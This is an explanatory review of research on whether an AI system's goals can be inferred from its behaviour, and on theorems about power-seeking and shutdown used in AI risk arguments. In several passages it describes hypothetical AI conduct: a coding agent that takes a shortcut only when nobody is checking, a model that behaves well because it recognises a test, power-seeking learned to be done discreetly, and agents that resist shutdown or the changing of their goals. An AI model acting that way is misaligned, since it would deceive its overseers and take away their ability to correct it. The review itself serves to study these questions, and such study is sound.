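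"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" finds that choosing the simplest explanation, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't pick out the right pair of planner and reward function. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives an explanation that is about as simple but has the opposite goal, because "choose the option with the lowest score" is about as short as "choose the option with the highest score". Some degenerate explanations are also close to the simplest possible. One is a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces the observed policy, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. Another is a perfectly rational planner whose reward is 1 for doing whatever the agent does, which is essentially Shah's construction.

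The degenerate pairs are simple, in that no other pair that fits the policy can be much shorter. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the policy, so it must be at least about as long as the policy's shortest description. A degenerate pair can be written by adding only a few instructions to that description.

They also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would accept for a human's behaviour is much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate planner would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

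The reversed explanation is harmless as long as the planner stays the same, because it predicts exactly the same actions. If the planner changes, the predictions can differ. Suppose the assistant prefers declining, and accepts only because it picks whichever option comes first in the menu. If its developers fix that flaw, it will start declining everything, whereas an assistant that really preferred accepting would carry on as before. Arguments about AI risk are often about what a system would do if it became more capable, and to predict that, an observer needs to separate the goal from the planner.

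Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that it's impossible to know what an agent wants. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences, so they must share some assumptions about what counts as rational. Looking inside a system can also help. A researcher who found that the assistant picks the first menu item without calculating any scores could rule out the first row of the table.

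### Predicting a known maximiser

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask whether an observer can predict an AI system's decisions in a new environment. They assume that the system maximises expected utility and that the observer knows its utility function. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where people have observed it.

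In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Suppose 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. A cures all of these patients and B cures half. Of the other 60%, a third recover with either treatment. The AI has all this information, and its objective is to maximise the number of patients who recover. It now has to treat people who also take a second drug, which gives them all healthy blood pressure.

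For the 40% who had healthy blood pressure anyway, nothing changes, and they contribute 0.2 to A's advantage over B. For the other 60%, there are no observations of either treatment combined with healthy blood pressure. A might now cure all of them and B none, or the reverse. So A's total advantage could be anything from

$$0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4 \quad \text{to} \quad 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$$

The AI must have some belief about this, but its past decisions don't reveal which, and so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

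The prediction gets easier if the new condition was common before. If 90% of patients had healthy blood pressure, the known cases would give A an advantage of 0.45, give or take 0.1, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose A. The prediction gets harder if the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what. Bellot and colleagues prove that in this case no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision.

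They also consider an AI that has adopted a proxy for the goal its developers can measure. Suppose whenever the patient is healthy by the developers' measure, there is at least a 90% chance the AI's measure is satisfied too. The guaranteed minimum for A's advantage drops from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, it drops to −1, the lowest possible value, and past behaviour is no guide.

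These results assume that the system is a maximiser, so they don't bear on whether capable systems have goals. But they do imply that someone who had proved that an AI system maximises some utility function, without knowing which, couldn't use its behaviour in testing to rule out any decision in a new environment.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A measure of goal-directedness needs a candidate goal, or a set of them, and a standard for how well the goal explains the behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use prediction as the standard. For a given utility function, they consider every average score an agent could achieve. For each score, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This gives a family of predictions that ranges from a perfect optimiser to an agent that chooses at random, without assuming anything else about how the agent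 behaves. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

$$\text{MEG} = \max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(\text{action}) - \log \frac{1}{\text{number of actions}}\right]$$

Here $q$ is one of the predictions in the family, and the average is over what the agent actually does. MEG is the improvement over guessing at random, and if there are several decisions, it sums the terms for each.

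Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, and its average log score is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$$

Guessing at random scores $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the family includes agents that try to minimise the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues say that such cases could be given a minus sign.

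They tested the measure in a small simulated world, where an agent has to reach a goal region without being blown off a cliff. They made the region one to four squares long and calculated MEG for the best policy in each case, first for the true reward and then for the best goal that a neural network could find:

| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
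| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the region is larger, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The agent also heads for the nearest squares, so a goal that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true reward does. An observer who trusted the measure would conclude that the agent wanted something narrower than the reward it was optimal for. With one-square goals the true reward scored higher, probably because the network's search isn't guaranteed to find the best goal.

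The result depends heavily on which variables the goal may refer to. If it may refer to the agent's own actions, every policy that never randomises gets the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal very little. If the agent cares about a variable that nobody thought to include, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network could avoid some of these problems, but they considered it less practical for now. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes measures that are easier to compute, based on whether a policy is nearly optimal for many reward functions that give reward in only a few states.

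Both approaches can mistake a lack of ability for a lack of goal-directedness. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best score its abilities allow} - \text{random score}}$$

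In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. The researchers tested the model on the parts of the task separately, such as measuring a single block, and simulated how tall its towers would be if it did every part that well. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 18 cm, and the model's actual towers average 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 2/3, because it achieved 2 cm of a possible 3 cm improvement over random.

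The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models didn't use their abilities fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Longer conversations didn't fully explain the drop, at least for the Gemini models. They generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

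The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a real trait. But all eight date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how much effort current agents make. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that training may have taught the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, and a model that follows such an aim will look less committed to the goal in the prompt.

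In their maze experiments, Arghal and colleagues (2026) also tested for goals that the task doesn't contain. When GPT-OSS-20B needed a key to unlock a door on its route, it succeeded in all 100 runs, so it can handle a sub-goal. The researchers then gave it two equally short routes, one of which passed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no preference between the routes would presumably do so about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without the key.

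MacDermott and colleagues define goal-directedness by how well a utility function predicts behaviour. A utility function that gave some weight to keys would probably predict these moves better than one that counted only the goal square. This doesn't show that the model wants keys, because a habit of walking towards them would produce the same moves. The model could have learned that habit from its training text, where a key in a maze usually has a use.

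### Planning that nobody built in

Direct evidence about internal structure comes mainly from small networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible, and planning ahead helps. The network has a general-purpose design called DRC and learns by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a planner or a model of the game.

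The researchers first used probes to find concepts in the network's activations that a planner would need. They then followed how plans formed there. Finally, they altered the plans and confirmed that this changed the agent's behaviour. As the plans emerged, the agent began to benefit from extra computing time when playing. A stored list of moves would gain nothing from extra time, so this also points to some kind of search. The method the network learned closely resembles a bidirectional search, which works forwards from the present situation and backwards from the desired one, with many parts of the search running in parallel.

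Bush and colleagues describe this as the first mechanistic evidence that model-free agents can learn to plan. The finding is good evidence that selection for performance can produce a planner, and therefore that the agent structure conjecture is at least sometimes true. It doesn't show that selection must produce one, since a different design or an easier game might have led to simpler rules.

The network seems to plan for one fixed task. The marked squares move from puzzle to puzzle, and the network has to keep track of them, but the aim is always to get boxes onto them. That aim could be built into the way the network searches, just as the charger is built into the list of best moves in the robot example. Wentworth's definition requires a search process that accepts a broad range of goals, and the Sokoban results don't establish that the network has one. Researchers could test for this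 by looking for a part of the network that represents the aim, changing it so that, say, the boxes should end up against the walls, and seeing whether the network plans sensibly for the new aim.

Language models are closer to the definition in one respect, because they accept almost any goal in a prompt. Arghal and colleagues cite several studies in which language models chose a later part of their output before generating the words leading up to it. In their own maze experiments, they decoded plans several moves long from GPT-OSS-20B's activations, as well as the rough map. The activations held more information about the map and the later moves before the model wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards.

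The map includes the goal square, so GPT-OSS-20B represents a goal, but that goal came from the prompt, and decoding alone doesn't show that the goal guides the moves. The researchers who studied the Sokoban network showed that its plans affect its behaviour, but not that a separate goal directs those plans. To show that a system has its own goal, a researcher would have to find a represented goal that stays the same when the prompt and the task change, then alter it and see the system's plans change to match.

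## What arguments about AI risk take from these results

Few arguments about AI risk rest entirely on theorems. One attempt comes from the reader who used Wentworth's repaired version of the good regulator theorem to argue that networks trained on open-ended tasks will model their environments. The reader expects the parts of a network that make nearly optimal decisions to gain influence during training until they dominate the network. According to the theorem, those parts should keep whatever information has mattered to performance, and on open-ended tasks a great deal of information matters. The reader then considers adding that the network will use its model "for something which resembles expected utility maximization".

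Wentworth replied that the steps were basically correct, although applying the theorem to a particular network would take careful setup. But the theorem supports only the claims about information. It assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, so it can't be evidence that training produces one.

In the 2023 post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues, without citing any theorem, that AIs able to complete long tasks tend to want things. Soares counts an AI as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Long tasks, such as a large and novel engineering project, run into unforeseen problems. A system that picked a new target after every setback would rarely finish, so Soares finds it almost tautological that a system that reliably finishes must keep returning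 to its target.

Selection could strongly favour persistence. Suppose a project meets 20 setbacks. A system with a 10% chance of changing course at each one finishes about 12% of its projects, while a system with a 1% chance finishes about 82%. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares connect wanting to training by arguing that training strengthens whatever in a network led to success, and that on hard, varied tasks a tendency to find ways round obstacles succeeds where memorised answers fail. This is an informal selection argument and does not depend on the theorems.

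People who use these results to argue about AI risk try to show up to four things: a capable system will understand its situation and its overseers, it will have goals of its own, those goals will be stable and wide in scope, and the system will seek power.

### Understanding the situation and the overseers

Part of the first conclusion could follow from the world-model theorems. If overseers' reactions affect whether an agent reaches its goals, the overseers are part of its environment. An agent that is competent enough at those goals must then encode how the overseers react to its actions, though it need not use that information.

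However, the theorem of Richens and colleagues applies poorly to overseers. It requires transition probabilities that never change, while people change how they supervise a system once they learn what it does. It also guarantees little about rare events. If an inspector stops one run in 500, an agent that ignores inspectors loses at most 0.2% of its runs, so it could still pass a very demanding performance test.

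The pressure is greater when being watched often changes the best action. For example, a coding agent might have a shortcut that earns an extra point if nobody checks the work and loses a point if somebody does. If somebody checks half the time, an agent that can't tell when gains nothing on average from the shortcut, while one that can tell gains half a point per task. Nayebi's theorem about memory covers such cases. If earlier observations reveal whether anyone is checking, and the best confident bet depends on this, the agent must remember it to achieve low regret. Whether training contains such cases depends on how developers score the runs.

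Understanding is not dangerous in itself, and the philosopher David Thorstad uses it as a reason to doubt arguments for AI risk. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he complains that many such arguments portray AI agents as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so. A system might grasp those reasons and not care about them, but Thorstad replies that this claim needs its own argument.

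### Goals of its own

Soares's definition of wanting covers goals that people give an agent as well as the agent's own. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner that reaches whichever room its owner names, despite closed doors and moved chairs, wants to be in that room until the next request arrives. Some readers objected that a language model could help with long tasks by suggesting a way around each obstacle when asked, without wanting anything itself. A defender of the post replied that a system that wants whatever people prompt it to want still counts as wanting things, and that whether people can control its wants is a separate question. This reply keeps the link between long tasks and wanting, but it no longer implies that the wants are the system's own.

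Soares separately makes the further claim that a system's target need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for, and admits to supporting it with "even less argument". For example, early humans wanted things like good meals and admiring friends, which led to many descendants only in ancestral conditions. Aliens watching them might have concluded that humans were trying to spread their genes as widely as possible, until the invention of birth control showed otherwise.

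The example shows that a selection process can produce goals that differ from its criterion. It is weaker as a prediction about AI, because evolution couldn't tell an animal what to pursue on a given day, whereas developers train systems to pursue whatever goal a request contains. The claim also relies on the structural sense of a goal. Two goals can produce the same behaviour until conditions change, so something inside the system must already favour one of them. None of the theorems proves this premise. A proof of the agent structure conjecture would come closest, but it would not show which goal the structure contains.

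### Goals that are stable and wide in scope

An agent can pursue a goal stubbornly for two days and then drop it. A coding agent that fixes a bug despite 20 setbacks has kept its target throughout the task, but it may have no preference about what happens afterwards. Training on many tasks selects against some kinds of lasting goals, since an agent that kept working on yesterday's bug would score badly today. But it doesn't select against a goal that every task serves, such as getting a high score, unless that goal lowers performance.

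Formal results are more helpful once an agent has goals about the future. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the usual argument that such an agent will try to keep its goals. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible will try to avoid becoming one that wants few, because the change would probably lead to fewer paperclips. Thorstad cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that keeping one's current goals is one of the few things agents would tend to pursue even if we assume little about their designers. Coherence theorems add only that the agent's choices are consistent. They apply equally to an agent that cares about the paperclips in one drawer and to one that cares about all the matter in the solar system.

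Wide scope therefore needs other support, and a critical review of Soares's post explains how a capable system might lack wide scope. An AI could aim both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, with integrity taking priority whenever the two conflict. Or its drive to finish could be built so that it doesn't extend to unfamiliar opportunities, such as a chance to turn on its developers. The reviewer considers both possible in principle but expects either to be quite difficult to achieve.

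### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain sub-goals, such as survival, are useful for almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a paper arguing that advanced AI could become dangerous, cites a theorem as its formal statement. The theorem comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent that sees the full state of a finite environment and follows an optimal policy for some reward function $R$, which gives each state a score. They define the power of a state $s$ as

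$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect starting from $s$, and $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. The average covers a range of reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

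Suppose the robot can either switch itself off for good or drive into the hall, from which it can reach and stay in any of nine rooms, counting the hall. Being off and being in each room carry rewards that are random numbers between 0 and 1. If the robot switches off, it collects the same reward forever, which averages 0.5. If it stays on, it can settle in the room with the highest reward, which averages 0.9. For a robot that looks far ahead, these averages are the powers of the two positions.

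The theorem about behaviour comes from rearranging rewards. If a reward function makes being off the best of the ten places to end up, swapping the reward for being off with that of one of the rooms makes staying on better. There are nine such swaps, so if all ten rewards differ, being off is best in only one arrangement in ten. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions to mean most rearrangements of any given set of rewards.

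The result depends on how far ahead the robot looks. If it cares only about the next step, it compares being off with being in the hall, and each is better in half the arrangements. So in this example, the theorem gives a strong conclusion only if we assume the wide scope that the previous conclusion was supposed to establish.

The theorem is also hard to combine with the world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues, which assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent then has the same long-run prospects from every state, so all states have nearly equal power for a far-sighted agent. Using both theorems in one risk argument would require assuming that the same shutdown is both reversible and permanent.

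*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. Its example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a cherry, an apple, or death by a ghost. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, and death is best in two of them. The argument also covers agents that don't choose the best ending, as long as their decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that rearranging the inputs that lead it to death makes it choose survival instead. A procedure that always picks death is not retargetable.

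Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the older learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the reward can't make it leave. An algorithm that explores well can learn to go wherever the reward is. They infer that sufficiently advanced training would produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. They also suggest that different rewards would instil different internal goals, but they label this as speculation.

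But retargetability also lets developers choose what an agent does. Both theorems take the reward function as an input and count the possible functions, but neither shows which ones developers will choose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that bad ones may be hard to avoid. A trained agent also may not pursue its reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner has argued against assuming that trained policies optimise reward.

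### Thorstad's criticism and Tarsney's reply

Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but valuing fairness and other people's welfare could still keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, even with no chance of being caught. The risk argument needs the claim about disempowerment, but the theorems come closest to establishing that power is useful.

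*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a reworked version of the paper, objects to predicting behaviour by counting states. Suppose that instead of switching off, the robot enters Dreamland, a network of 90 connected states in which it counts sheep and from which it can never return. There are now 99 places to end up, and 90 of them are in Dreamland, so about 91% of arrangements favour going there. If the theorem is a guide to behaviour, developers can solve the shutdown problem by adding Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, including in the original example.

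Thorstad also doubts that rearranged values are relevant to a trained agent. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her would prefer robbery if the values of the two options were swapped, but that doesn't mean the person is honest only by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more arrangements that favour crime, but it hardly makes the person more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an agent's training could make some values far more likely than others.

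Tarsney responds to the complaint that nobody had a satisfactory general proof. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries over final outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, it is at least as good for every goal and better for some. An expected utility maximiser with a randomly generated utility function is therefore more likely to choose that position over the other. "Randomly generated" means that the process favours no outcome in advance, rules out no utility function, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

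The Dreamland objection doesn't apply to this result because the result doesn't depend on counting states. With some idealisation, an agent that stays on can do nothing, which brings about whatever would have happened without it, and it can do other things too. The agent may also give something up or take a risk for the extra options. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what random agents will choose.

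The proof compares two kinds of influence. With four possible outcomes, an agent might choose between these options:

- Rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others.
- Raise any one outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others.

An agent that likes three outcomes equally and hates the fourth should rule out the fourth, which guarantees an outcome it likes. Raising one outcome's chance to 1/2 would give it an outcome it likes only 5/6 of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome should raise that outcome's chance to 1/2, because ruling out another outcome would raise it only to 1/3. Which option is more powerful therefore depends on the kind of goal the agent has.

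Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be attractive under almost any goal. It may predict little in a world where many strong parties limit one another. Power also doesn't always come at other people's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever the others suggested, each of them has complete power over the toppings.

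Tarsney acknowledges that the paper doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones. It therefore restores the claim that power is useful for many goals, but doesn't answer Thorstad's objection that training could make some goals much more likely than others. That objection seems decisive against treating the fraction of goals that favour power as the probability that a trained system will seek it, but it doesn't show that the probability is low.

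### Deliberate training and observed conduct

People worried about AI can give up the counting argument. Laboratories train systems to finish long tasks because customers want this, and anyone can see that the systems do it. This establishes the behavioural part of the argument about goals without a theorem. Soares then needs only one further step to conclude that such systems will resist being shut down, which is that developers will have built something that excels at noticing and removing obstacles, and their attempt to turn it off will be an obstacle too.

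The weak point is the assumption that a system trained to overcome some obstacles will try to overcome all of them. Developers can include obstacles that the system should respect, such as a refused permission, and lower its score when it gets round them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* responds that penalising power-seeking where developers see it could teach a system to do it discreetly, because power-seeking often leads to useful results. This is another informal selection argument, and it assumes the system can tell when someone is watching. The paper also reports a 2023 finding that language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in a game took the most power-seeking actions.

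Experiments are needed to show whether today's systems resist shutdown for such reasons. *The Veto Variable* claims proofs or measurements of power-seeking only for restricted settings, such as small grid worlds, and calls it an open question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as a cost. Thorstad offers anecdotal evidence on the other side. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons when asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. This shows that the model could recognise the problem, but a model's answer about what it would do is weaker evidence than what it does during a task.

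Comparing what several systems do during tasks could test the claim that selection for success leads to one kind of conduct. Suppose two equally capable systems took the same tests, and one cheated in 1% of runs and the other in 50%. That result wouldn't fit the claim, and differences in training could plausibly explain it. But if the developer of the system that cheated more had released it anyway, the result would also count against relying on developers to train bad conduct away.

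However, cheating doesn't measure goals. A model may cheat out of habit or because it misunderstood the rules, and it may behave well because it recognised a test. A low rate of cheating also doesn't show what a system would do if it had an opportunity that none of the tests contained, which is the situation that worries Soares.

### Using the theorems for safety

The same theorems can support attempts to make AI safer. If a competent agent's choices encode what it expects its actions to do, overseers could recover those expectations and use them to check a plan before the agent carries it out. Richens and colleagues mention that one benefit of having access to an agent's world model is being able to predict its behaviour in safety-critical settings.

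Small errors in the recovered model can compound over a long plan. Suppose all 20 steps of a plan must work, and overseers use the recovered model to estimate a 95% chance of success for each. Their estimate for the whole plan is then 36%. If every step's estimate could be off by 2 percentage points in the same direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 23% to 54%. Rare accidents are a bigger problem, because the recovery procedure can miss them entirely. The procedure also assumes that the agent sincerely pursues the goals in the questions, so it is least reliable for an agent that has something to hide.

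Another approach is to build a predictor without goals. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose one called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part forms theories to explain data, another uses those theories to answer questions, and both track their uncertainty. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that estimates whether an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm.

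The theorems are compatible with this proposal. A forecaster that never acts could meet Nayebi's conditions for a predictive world model, so the theorems don't imply that a system with knowledge must also have goals. But they also don't show that a trained predictor would lack goals. One commenter on Soares's post expects that an AI good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals, and that its main goal probably wouldn't be answering questions. Finding the answer to a hard question can be a long task full of obstacles, so Soares's argument may apply to the search for answers even if the system never acts in the outside world. Someone could also turn a predictor into an agent by connecting it to a program that carries out whichever action has the best forecast.
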